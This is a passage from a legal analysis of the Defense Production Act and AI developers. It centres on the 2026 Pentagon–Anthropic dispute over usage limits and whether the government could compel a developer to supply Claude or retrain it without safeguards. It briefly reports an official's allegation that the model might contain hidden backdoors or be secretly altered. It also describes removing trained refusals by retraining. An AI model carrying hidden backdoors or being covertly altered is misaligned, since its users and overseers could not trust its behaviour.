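The Act's main powers then lapsed on 30 September 2025, while Congress was still debating its scope and possible reforms. The government shut down the next day for lack of funding, and the powers returned only when Congress passed a law to reopen it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025), the Senate had rejected motions to take up the spending bill 12 times by 4 November. It passed an amended bill by 60 votes to 40 on 10 November. The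 House passed the bill by 222 to 209 two days later, and Trump signed it that evening.

During those six weeks agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add a priority rating to a contract that lacked one, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The firm cites a GAO figure of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal 2018 to 2024. At that pace the government would normally have issued about 41,000 in six weeks:

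2,500,000 ÷ 7 years ≈ 357,000 a year, and 357,000 × 42/365 ≈ 41,000.

The real disruption was probably smaller, since existing rated contracts stayed binding. Many military purchases are orders under umbrella contracts, which fix the terms once and let an agency place orders as needed. Haynes Boone thought agencies could arguably keep placing rated orders under umbrella contracts that were already rated, since the sunset clause protects the "carrying out" of existing contracts.

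Section 707 also stayed in force, because Congress had exempted it from the sunset clause. It protects a company from damages if obeying an order under the Act makes it break another commitment, such as a delivery date for a commercial customer. A supplier that accepted a new rated order in mid-October would still have been taking a risk, because the commercial customer could have argued that the government had no power to issue the order and that Section 707 therefore did not cover it.

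The short lapse freed a company in Larkspur's position from all compulsory orders, because the company had no rated contract to carry out and the government could not make it accept one.

The Act's previous lapse was much longer, from October 1990 to August 1991, and spanned the Gulf War's air and ground campaigns. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush filled part of the gap with an order that relied on other statutes, including a section of the Selective Service Act that lets the president place compulsory orders with manufacturers for the armed forces. That section covers "articles or materials", so using it to demand access to an AI model on a developer's servers would be awkward. It also does not replace the Defense Production Act's power to collect information.

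### Section 705 during a lapse

The information power was more likely than the supply powers to have survived the lapse, because section 705 appears to give it two more years. BIS could therefore have argued that its surveys remained compulsory throughout October. A company could have pointed to a note in the U.S. Code that refers readers to the sunset clause for the section's termination, but such notes come from the Code's editors and do not settle the question.

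Even on the government's reading, the power to demand information might have survived the lapse without its criminal penalty. The two-year phrase appears only in the first subsection, which also lets a court order a witness to comply with a subpoena and punish disobedience as contempt. The criminal penalty for ignoring a demand is in a separate subsection, which lacks the phrase. Section 706 preserves prosecutions for offenses committed before the Act's powers end, so it would not cover a refusal during the lapse. A company that ignored a survey in October 2025 might therefore have faced a court order but not a prosecution. The government would reply that Congress could not have meant to extend the power for two years while dropping its penalties.

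The confidentiality rule has the same problem because it is also in a separate subsection without the two-year phrase. An official who leaked Larkspur's 2024 answers during the lapse could have claimed that the rule had expired. The Trade Secrets Act would still have applied, since it is a permanent law. It makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without authority.

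No court seems to have had to decide these questions, and they became less urgent for a while when U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), enacted in November, set a new expiry date of 30 January 2026. The law also treats its funding provisions as having begun on 1 October, which the government might cite if someone challenged an action taken in the gap. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless counts October and November as a lapse.

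The annual defense bill, which became law on 18 December, moved the Act's expiration date again, to 30 September 2026. It had the same effect as a stand-alone Senate bill that would have extended the Act for one year without other changes. Congress had renewed the Act for five years in 2014 and six in 2018, but the two extensions that followed the 2025 lapse together covered less than eleven months. The Congressional Research Service noted that short extensions give members more time to debate amendments. The pending amendments it cited, as late as February 2026, concerned fossil fuels, housing and the committee that coordinates the Act's use, and none concerned AI.

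### How long a duty like this can last

Biden's reporting duties lasted less than fifteen months from his signature and less than a year from BIS's survey. A finished rule would have been harder to remove, because BIS would have had to publish the repeal, take comments for at least 30 days under section 709, and defend its reasons if anyone sued. But Trump's instruction to grant exemptions could have left the rule with little effect while BIS worked on the repeal. The new Congress could also have used the Congressional Review Act to cancel a rule finished in late 2024, with simple majorities and the president's signature. That law would then have barred BIS from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation, so finishing the rule in late 2024 might have left a later president with fewer options than leaving it unfinished did.

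A president could quickly sign an order restoring the duties, but BIS took 88 days to send its survey after Biden signed his. If a president had signed an identical order on 12 November 2025, the day the Act came back into force, Commerce's 90-day deadline would have fallen on 10 February 2026. At the time, the Act was due to expire on 30 January, 11 days before that deadline.

If Trump had instead kept Biden's order and BIS had finished its rule, Larkspur's quarterly notice would have been due on 15 October 2025, two weeks into the lapse, with much of the government closed. The sunset clause preserves any contract or other obligation "entered into" before the Act expires. That wording fits a deal much better than a duty imposed by regulation on a company that never agreed to it. A supplier that had signed a rated contract in September would still have been bound in October. But to make Larkspur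 report, the government would have had only the untested two-year phrase in section 705.

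## February 2026: the Pentagon threatens to use the Act against Anthropic

The Act had been back in force for a little over three months when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. Unlike Larkspur, Anthropic already sold to the government, and the two were arguing over the terms. Much of what the public knows comes from the lawsuit that followed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

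### The contract and its two limits

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work supplied through Anthropic's partner companies. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts with the same ceiling that summer, according to Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026), an NPR report.

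Military users had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. By January 2026 it let them analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a human.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. If an officer had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, Anthropic might never have found out.

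### "Any lawful use"

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every usage limit and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two prohibitions. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

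Hegseth then made the demand general in a memorandum issued on 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave his staff 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

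OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lawful-use terms by late February, according to the NPR report, although Axios reported in *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* that Google still had to accept them for classified work. Claude was then the only model the military used in classified systems. A defense official told Axios that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

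### The meeting on 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, with his deputy, two under secretaries and the department's top lawyer present. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He also brought up the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which the military had used Claude through the software company Palantir. The Pentagon believed Anthropic had complained to Palantir about it, which Amodei denied.

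Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses of its services. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would let the military exclude it from sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without its limits on their use.

Accounts differ on whether Hegseth meant to choose between invoking the Act and applying the label. Lin and Axios both described them as alternatives. Pentagon officials told NPR that he planned to do both, while another person close to the discussion mentioned only the possible loss of the $200 million contract.

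Officials also described two kinds of order. One official told NPR that Anthropic would have to let the military use its tools "if they want to or not", which sounds like access to the existing model on new terms. Another told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt Claude to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. That would require new work from Anthropic's engineers. The Act might well support the first order but not the second. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe.

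### The arguments over the two limits

Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. This leaves open why the department would not accept a ban on things it did not want to do.

The department answered that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a usage limit. An officer under attack might not have time for that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage limits, but a military could reasonably worry about an exception that depends on a phone call.

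Amodei (2026) replied publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal did not address this objection, because Amodei believed the law still allowed the surveillance he described.

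The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on weapons. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability.

### Refusal and designation

On the same Thursday, Parnell wrote that if Anthropic did not agree by 5:01 p.m. on Friday, the department would end the partnership and "deem them a supply chain risk". He did not mention the Act, and AP concluded that defense officials appeared to be backing away from it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request.

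At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing, "We don't need it, we don't want it". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two separate procurement statutes, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Amodei (2026) said on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

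The government does not appear to have invoked the Act. Anthropic's lawsuit in California challenged the president's post, Hegseth's post and the designation, none of which relied on the Act. Lin described the Act only as something Hegseth had proposed using. Using Title I would normally have required a written finding that a military program needed the work, followed by a rated order, and neither has become public.

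The government came closest to compelling Anthropic during the handover. Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude and threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth wrote that the company "will continue to provide" its services in the meantime. Neither cited a law that would require this, and neither needed one, because Amodei had already offered to keep the models available during a transition.

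Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the results so far conflict. In California, Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Her permanent injunction covers the designation under the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (Morse 2026, *The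 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now the second designation stands, so the Pentagon can still tell contractors to keep Claude out of its work.

### Reactions in Washington

Republicans had led the objections to Biden's use of the Act on AI developers in 2024, but this time two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, were among the first to object. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quoted a statement they released the day after the meeting. Warren said that Congress had meant the Act to mobilize the economy for defense, not to help Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies". The senators also warned that using it this way would shatter bipartisan support for a strong Act. That support mattered because the Act was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

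Many on the right were also critical. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government was willing to do to change their products, and might encourage foreign governments to make similar demands. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the technology-minded right, filed briefs for Anthropic in the Washington case. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, joined the latter's brief. The briefs concerned the designation, so they are only indirect evidence of what conservatives thought of using the Act.

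Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, but wrote that a company may criticize the government "and decline its business". He objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of its product while the military depends on that vendor for its missions. By that reasoning, Anthropic was free to stop doing business with the Pentagon, which is hard to reconcile with a threat to force it to continue.

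### Essential and a risk

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one labeled Anthropic a security risk and the other labeled Claude essential to national security. Lin made a similar point when she concluded that the government did not really fear sabotage.

A supplier can be both essential and a risk, though. Suppose a military base gets all its electricity from one private power station, and the owner reserves the right to cut the supply during missions he disapproves of. His condition is dangerous because the base depends on the station. The commander could reasonably try to compel the owner to keep the power on, or find another source and stop buying from him.

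The majority in Washington took a view close to the commander's. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute the majority applied covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate or disrupt a system, while the one in the California case refers to an "adversary". The majority therefore did not require bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it was enough that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation, though the dissenting judge would have required malice. If the risk is only that a supplier will refuse, Hegseth's two threats were alternative ways of dealing with the same problem.

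The contradiction is real if the risk is sabotage, as the Pentagon claimed in March. Michael wrote on 2 March that Anthropic was a "hostile party" whose model might contain hidden backdoors. Someone who believed that would be unlikely to order the same company to build a new version of the model for use in war. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If so, Anthropic's signature on 27 February would not have removed the risk, and Hegseth's offer to drop the matter if the company signed makes little sense.

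The threats also conflict in practice if Hegseth meant to carry out both, as officials told NPR. The military got Claude through partner companies, so banning those companies from dealing with Anthropic would have cut off the easiest way to fill a compulsory order.

### What refusal cost each side

Anthropic's refusal fits the prediction that a developer with plenty of other revenue will give up a federal contract over the condition on lawful use. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $380 billion. In 2021, a threat of compulsion got most chip makers to answer Raimondo's questions, but they could satisfy her with partial answers. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to abandon two limits that it considered essential to its purpose, and left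 it little room to compromise.

The designation threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue than the loss of the contract did. Anthropic told the court that if all the government's measures stood, they would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's ceiling. The government offered no evidence against this estimate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures.

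Most of that pressure came through other companies, so it could also reach a developer like Larkspur that has never sold to the government. If Larkspur's customers include defense contractors, a ban on "any commercial activity" would force them to choose between Larkspur and their Pentagon contracts. Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a boycott. The designation that survives is narrower and lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its own contracts.

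None of this gave the Pentagon the unrestricted access it had wanted. It could stop buying from Anthropic because it had alternatives: xAI had just won approval for classified work, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Stopping also required no cooperation from Anthropic, whereas an order to rework Claude would have depended on the company's engineers. In November Michael said on CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He still called Anthropic a supply chain risk because, he said, its terms of service ruled out things the department needed.

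## Whether the Act could force a developer to supply or change a model

Hegseth never sent Anthropic an order under the Act, so no court has decided what Title I could have made the company do. Officials had described two possible orders. One would have required Anthropic to supply the existing Claude on new terms, and the other would have required it to rework Claude without safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued the day after the meeting that the legal answer depends on which order the government meant.

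The government could also demand only priority access to a model that anyone can buy, or use its buying power to make a developer add safeguards. All of these demands require a written national-defense determination, which the Secretary of Defense makes for military programs. They differ in the legal power they rely on and the other findings officials must make.

| What the government demands | Title I power | Further finding |
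|---|---|---|
| Priority access to a model already on sale | Priority | None |
| A first contract with a firm that sells nothing to the government | Required acceptance | The firm is capable of the work |
| The same model without usage restrictions | Required acceptance, or allocation | The firm is capable; for allocation, a shortage that rated orders cannot cure without severe disruption, if at all |
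| A model retrained to remove its safeguards | Required acceptance | The firm is capable of the retraining |
| Added safety or security measures | Terms of a rated order, or conditions on an allocation | For an order, the firm is capable; for an allocation, a shortage, plus a scarcity finding that the president approves if Commerce controls general civilian distribution |

### Priority access to a model already on sale

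Suppose a developer that already has a Pentagon contract can answer 10 million requests an hour, and its other customers send 9.5 million an hour at the busiest time of day. If the Pentagon places a DO-rated order for 1 million an hour, the developer has room for only half of it at that time, so it must turn away 500,000 requests an hour from customers with unrated orders. At night, when half its machines are idle, it turns nobody away, because a supplier has to rearrange its work only when it could not otherwise deliver on time.

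The developer must also put the rating on its own purchases to fill the order. If it rents its machines, the cloud company has to put that order ahead of unrated ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) excuses suppliers from rating orders below $125,000, but this does little for a company that spends far more than that on computing.

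The developer cannot refuse the order, though it can dispute the delivery date. If it cannot deliver by the date in the order, it must say so and offer the earliest date it can meet. It cannot cite a conflict with unrated orders as the reason. Section 707 protects the developer if a commercial customer sues over a delay the order caused.

A supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for "comparable unrated orders", or impose different terms on it. In its 2024 rule, BIS added that suppliers do not have to give rated orders better terms either. Under an ordinary rated order, then, the government gets what other customers get, on the same terms, but sooner. Rozenshtein considered this power well established for software as well as hardware, and thought it was not at issue between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

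### A first contract with an unwilling seller

Larkspur could not reject a rated order simply because it prefers not to deal with the government. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) tells suppliers to accept "every rated order received" unless the section provides otherwise. It then lists five grounds on which a supplier may refuse. The two that matter most for AI apply when:

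- the buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment";
- the order is "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

BIS left both grounds for rejecting an order unchanged when it revised the rules in 2024. A supplier can use them only if it "does not discriminate among customers", so Larkspur could not hold the Pentagon to a term that it waives for everyone else. The list of grounds also begins "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce", which lets the department order a supplier to accept anyway.

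Neither ground applies if the Pentagon wants the access that Larkspur sells to any business, on the standard terms. Larkspur might object that its customers pay in advance, while federal agencies generally pay after delivery. That would be a real objection about payment terms, but the Pentagon could settle it by finding a way to pay when other customers do, and Commerce could override it.

A supplier may also reject a rated order for an item it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for the item in the past two years. If Larkspur's engineers used an unreleased model stronger than anything the company sells, Larkspur could reject a rated order for it. If Larkspur had sold some of the model's capacity to a few partners, it would have to accept rated orders up to the amount or the share it had sold, whichever was greater. For example, if partners had bought 5 percent of the model's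 output, the Pentagon could require Larkspur to supply at least 5 percent. A developer determined to keep a model from the military therefore has a reason not to sell it to anyone.

The rules also allow more time than the three days Hegseth gave Anthropic. A supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, and must give written reasons for a rejection. If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic a DO order on 24 February, the day of the meeting, the answer would have been due on 17 March. Only an emergency preparedness order can require a faster answer, and it must allow at least 12 hours if the hazard is imminent or six if it has already occurred.

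Baker doubted that the statute clearly covers new contracts, but he noted that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security said on their websites that it does, and that the 2012 executive order delegates a power "to require acceptance". The 2001 gas orders to California's suppliers followed the same view. Larkspur's better argument is that half its machines are idle, so the order needs no priority and the power to compel acceptance does not apply. The government would answer that a customer the seller refuses to serve ranks behind every other customer, so the order does need priority. A court would probably accept that answer for a product Larkspur already sells to the public.

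Baker also wrote that the Act does not require companies to accept less than fair market value, though he thought it was unclear how to set that value in an emergency. Larkspur publishes its prices, so fair market value would be easier to set than it was for ventilators in 2020.

### The same model without its usage terms

Hegseth's demand was harder to fit into the rules because he wanted a model that Anthropic already supplied, but without two of the limits Anthropic attached to it. The central dispute is whether that would be the same product or a new one.

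Rozenshtein set out both positions. The government would say that Claude without the contractual limits has the same weights and abilities, and that only the contract would change. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers no one a Claude without them. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, whose 2024 memo on existing AI authorities covered the Act, as saying that neither argument is "a slam dunk".

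The facts of the dispute partly support each side. The two limits existed only in the contract, so an officer could have crossed one without anyone changing the code, which suggests a single product that could be sold under two sets of terms. But the Pentagon had agreed to the limits in 2025, and no customer had ever bought Claude without them.

A rough comparison is a rental company that lets customers drive its vans only on paved roads. If the Army ordered 50 vans to cross a desert, the vans would be the same, but the company would be taking on a risk that it had always refused and that the rental price did not cover. Anthropic's limits served a similar purpose. Amodei said the limit on weapons was there because the models were not reliable enough to run them. Section 707 would not fully protect a company that complied, because Baker read it as covering broken contracts but not tort claims,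 meaning suits by people whom a product has injured.

The dispute over whether Anthropic's usage policy is a term of sale or part of the product matters less than it seems under Commerce's rules, because Anthropic could reject the order either way. It could do so because the buyer will not meet its regular terms, if the policy is a term of sale, or because it does not supply the item ordered, if the policy is part of the product. Commerce would have to override the rejection in either case.

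Commerce's wording would also help Anthropic. Commerce's rule lets a company reject an order for "a service not performed", and Anthropic had chosen not to supply Claude without the two limits. The Transportation Department's parallel rule for civil transport, as given in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), instead covers a service "not capable of being" performed. That wording would hurt Anthropic, which was plainly capable of supplying Claude without the limits.

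All these protections exist only in regulations, which Bullock and colleagues pointed out do not limit the president's own power under the statute to require acceptance. Bullock also told the AP, for *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), that the government might try to overrule a rejection. Only Commerce can do that under the rule, even though it has delegated to the Pentagon the authority to rate its own orders.

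Once Commerce had overridden the rejection, a court would have to decide what section 101 permits. Much would depend on whether Claude without the limits is an existing product or a new one. If it is an existing product, the government is requiring a capable company to perform a contract, and the statute does not specify whose terms the contract must use. If it is a new product, the government is relying on a power that Baker did not find in the text. He wrote that if Congress meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily supply, that "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine would also push a court toward requiring a clear statement from Congress.

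### "Upon such conditions"

The government's strongest reply would rely on the president's allocation power instead of rated orders. Section 101 also lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. Access to Claude is a service, and a limit on its use is a condition. On this reading, the president chooses the conditions, so it doesn't matter whether Claude without the limits is a new product. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of this language arguably favors the government.

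Commerce's rules would also make an allocation order harder for Anthropic to refuse than a rated order. According to the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, a company must accept every allocation order, and none of the grounds for rejecting rated orders apply. A company that cannot comply fully must explain why and comply as far as it can.

One good answer to this reply is that Commerce has committed itself to using allocation only when supply is too short for rated orders to meet defense needs, or when rated orders would cause "a severe and prolonged disruption" to the ordinary economy. Commerce added this limit, which is not in section 101(a), and it applies even when the government wants a service only for itself. Claude was not in short supply in February 2026, since the Pentagon was already using it and disliked the terms.

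The government could answer that there was no supply of unrestricted models for classified work, since Claude was then the only model in those systems. Fygi made a similar point to Senator Gramm in 2001, when he said that the cause of a shortage did not affect the Energy Department's authority. The government's answer would have been much weaker by the end of that week, when xAI had approval for classified work and OpenAI had a deal.

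The allocation rules also bar a company from imposing terms on allocated goods or services that differ from its terms "prior to receiving the allocation order". Commerce evidently wrote this to stop companies from punishing the government with worse terms. The restriction binds the company, so it does not strictly prevent Commerce from demanding better terms. Commerce could try to do that through a directive, a kind of allocation order that requires a company to take or refrain from certain actions. But the rules' examples of directives all concern resources, such as stopping production of an item or diverting materials from one purpose to another. None resembles an order to stop enforcing a contract.

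To allocate something is to divide it among the people who want it, and the conditions the statute allows most naturally bind the person who receives a share. In 1951 a factory that received steel had to use it for the purpose on its allotment. Hegseth wanted the reverse, with the Pentagon, as the recipient, using the clause to remove the supplier's conditions. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court refused to find a vast power in the word "regulate", which suggests that it would examine a similar claim about "conditions" closely.

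Joel Dodge, the Vanderbilt lawyer who had told AP that the threat was unprecedented, expected the government to lose because its position seemed "very out of bounds under the text of the law". Dodge was probably too confident about the existing model. Anthropic would have a modest advantage while Commerce's present rules stand. But Commerce could rewrite the rules after 30 days of public comment, or sooner if it found urgent and compelling circumstances, and a court would then have to rule on the statute alone. Rozenshtein may well be right that the statute's wording favors the government.

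### Retraining a model

In the later stages of training, a developer teaches a model to refuse certain requests, mostly by rewarding it for refusing. Removing those safeguards means training the model again until it complies. An order to do that would require new work from the developer's engineers and produce different weights, so Anthropic could more easily call the result an item it does not supply.

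The government has an argument from the text of the Act and Commerce's rules, which define "services" to include any effort "needed for or incidental to" the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein suggested that the government could describe the retraining of Claude in those words. But the definition only settles what kinds of work Title I covers. Larkspur's engineers could build software for tanks, and that would also be a service, but the definition does not by itself let the president make Larkspur start doing it.

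The pandemic orders are a weak precedent. GM and Ford made ventilators, which they do not ordinarily make, but they partnered with medical device companies, and GM had begun before Trump signed his order. Baker thought that officials had settled such questions case by case. None of the cases establishes how a court should rule when a company refuses to build something because it considers it dangerous.

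The Act excludes employment contracts, so the government can order Anthropic to retrain Claude but cannot order any particular researcher to do the work. Researchers who joined the company because of its views on safety might resign. The government could instead order Anthropic to supply the weights, then retrain the model with its own staff or another contractor. That would raise the same-product question again, because Anthropic sells access to its models, not copies of the weights.

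### The Apple comparison

The nearest parallel is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it unlock iPhones. In the best-known case, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple in February 2016 to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a phone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. Apple asked the court to cancel the order. The government dropped the case in late March, after someone else had found a way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on it.

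A magistrate judge in Brooklyn ruled for Apple in a drug case, concluding that the FBI wanted a power that Congress "chose not to confer". The demand he rejected was milder than the one in California, because the phone ran an older operating system and Apple could have extracted the data without writing new software.

In both cases the government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. Courts use it to fill gaps in other laws. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court let a judge use it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. But the Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was, and whether the FBI needed the help, and a company can contest each of those points.

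Title I is a stronger basis, as Rozenshtein argued, because it expressly gives the president power to compel private companies. The Brooklyn judge's main reason, that Congress had withheld the power, would therefore not directly apply. A company could not avoid an order under Title I by arguing that it was too far removed from the matter, since the president may choose any person he finds capable. Courts also tend to defer to presidents on what national defense requires, whereas the FBI was asking for help with ordinary criminal investigations.

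But the demand on Anthropic would have been larger than the one on Apple in the iPhone litigation. Apple would have written one tool for one phone and could have kept it in its own offices. A retrained Claude would have been a lasting product in the military's hands, doing things Anthropic had built the original to refuse. Rozenshtein thought courts might be reluctant to force a company to build something "fundamentally at odds with its own product", even if a substantive statute supported the government. In 2021, Baker had mentioned the iPhone litigation as both a model for testing the Act's reach and a deterrent.

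If a court considered only the Act, the government would probably lose a case over forcing a developer to retrain a model, unless it could show that no other developer could meet a pressing military need.

### Training as expression

Anthropic could also argue that an order to retrain Claude would violate the First Amendment. The company decides what values to train into its models and publishes a long document describing them. If those decisions are editorial choices, as Rozenshtein put it, an order to strip the values out would compel the company to express values it rejects. Apple made a related argument in the San Bernardino case, that forcing it to write code was compelled speech, but the case ended before the court ruled on it.

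The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without finally ruling on the laws. But Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a company engages in expression when it assembles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to get a mix it likes better.

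A developer would say that it does something similar when it decides which requests its model should refuse. But Justice Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a company tells an AI tool to remove hateful content and the tool decides what counts as hateful. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, raised similar doubts. Anthropic could reply that its staff wrote down the values and deliberately trained the model toward them. This reply is stronger for the general values than for any one answer, which nobody at the company has seen or approved.

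The government could also argue that much of what it wanted Claude for does not look like speech. A program that picks a target for a drone or sorts millions of location records does not address an audience. In such uses, the limits trained into the model work more like a safety catch than an editorial policy.

The other argument comes from *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members and said hosting recruiters forced them to endorse it. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, reasoning that the law regulated conduct, that nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools' own, and that Congress could have imposed the requirement directly. Few people would think a classified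 military system speaks for Anthropic, and Anthropic, like the schools, could go on criticizing the government in public.

*FAIR* helps the government most if it wants the existing model without the contractual limits, because dropping a term of sale is much like letting a recruiter on campus. The case helps less if the government wants the model retrained. The law schools had to send some emails and post some notices about the recruiters, which the Court treated as incidental. Anthropic's researchers would have to write training material that teaches Claude to behave in ways they consider wrong, and the whole purpose of the order would be to make them produce it.

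If a court found that the order compelled speech, the government would have to show that it needed this particular company's help, which would be hard when other developers had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Whether the order would compel speech is unsettled, as Rozenshtein wrote, and a judge could avoid the question by deciding that the Act does not authorize retraining. The retaliation claim that Anthropic won before Judge Lin concerned the company's public criticism and did not settle whether a model's training is speech.

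### How a case would run

Anthropic would probably first reject the order in writing within 15 working days, citing the grounds in Commerce's rules. If Commerce then directed it to accept, the company would have to choose between disobeying and suing. Willfully violating Title I or an order under it is a crime, with the same maximum penalties as ignoring a section 705 demand. The government could also seek an injunction, and contempt can cost a company much more than the criminal fine.

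According to Rozenshtein, Bullock therefore thought that a company in Anthropic's position would comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that preserves the status quo until a judge can hear both sides. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. Section 707 reduces the risk of complying because it protects a company from contract damages for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

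The steel companies also obeyed under protest and sued in 1952, after President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize their mills on 8 April. One judge refused emergency relief the next day, another granted an injunction on 30 April, and the Supreme Court ruled for the companies on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Anthropic's suit over its designation moved at a similar speed. It sued on 9 March 2026, and Lin blocked the government's actions 17 days later.

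To get emergency relief, a company has to show that it will probably win, that it faces harm that money cannot repair, and that an order would serve the public interest. The last requirement is hard to meet against the military. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises because it found that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the possible harm to marine mammals.

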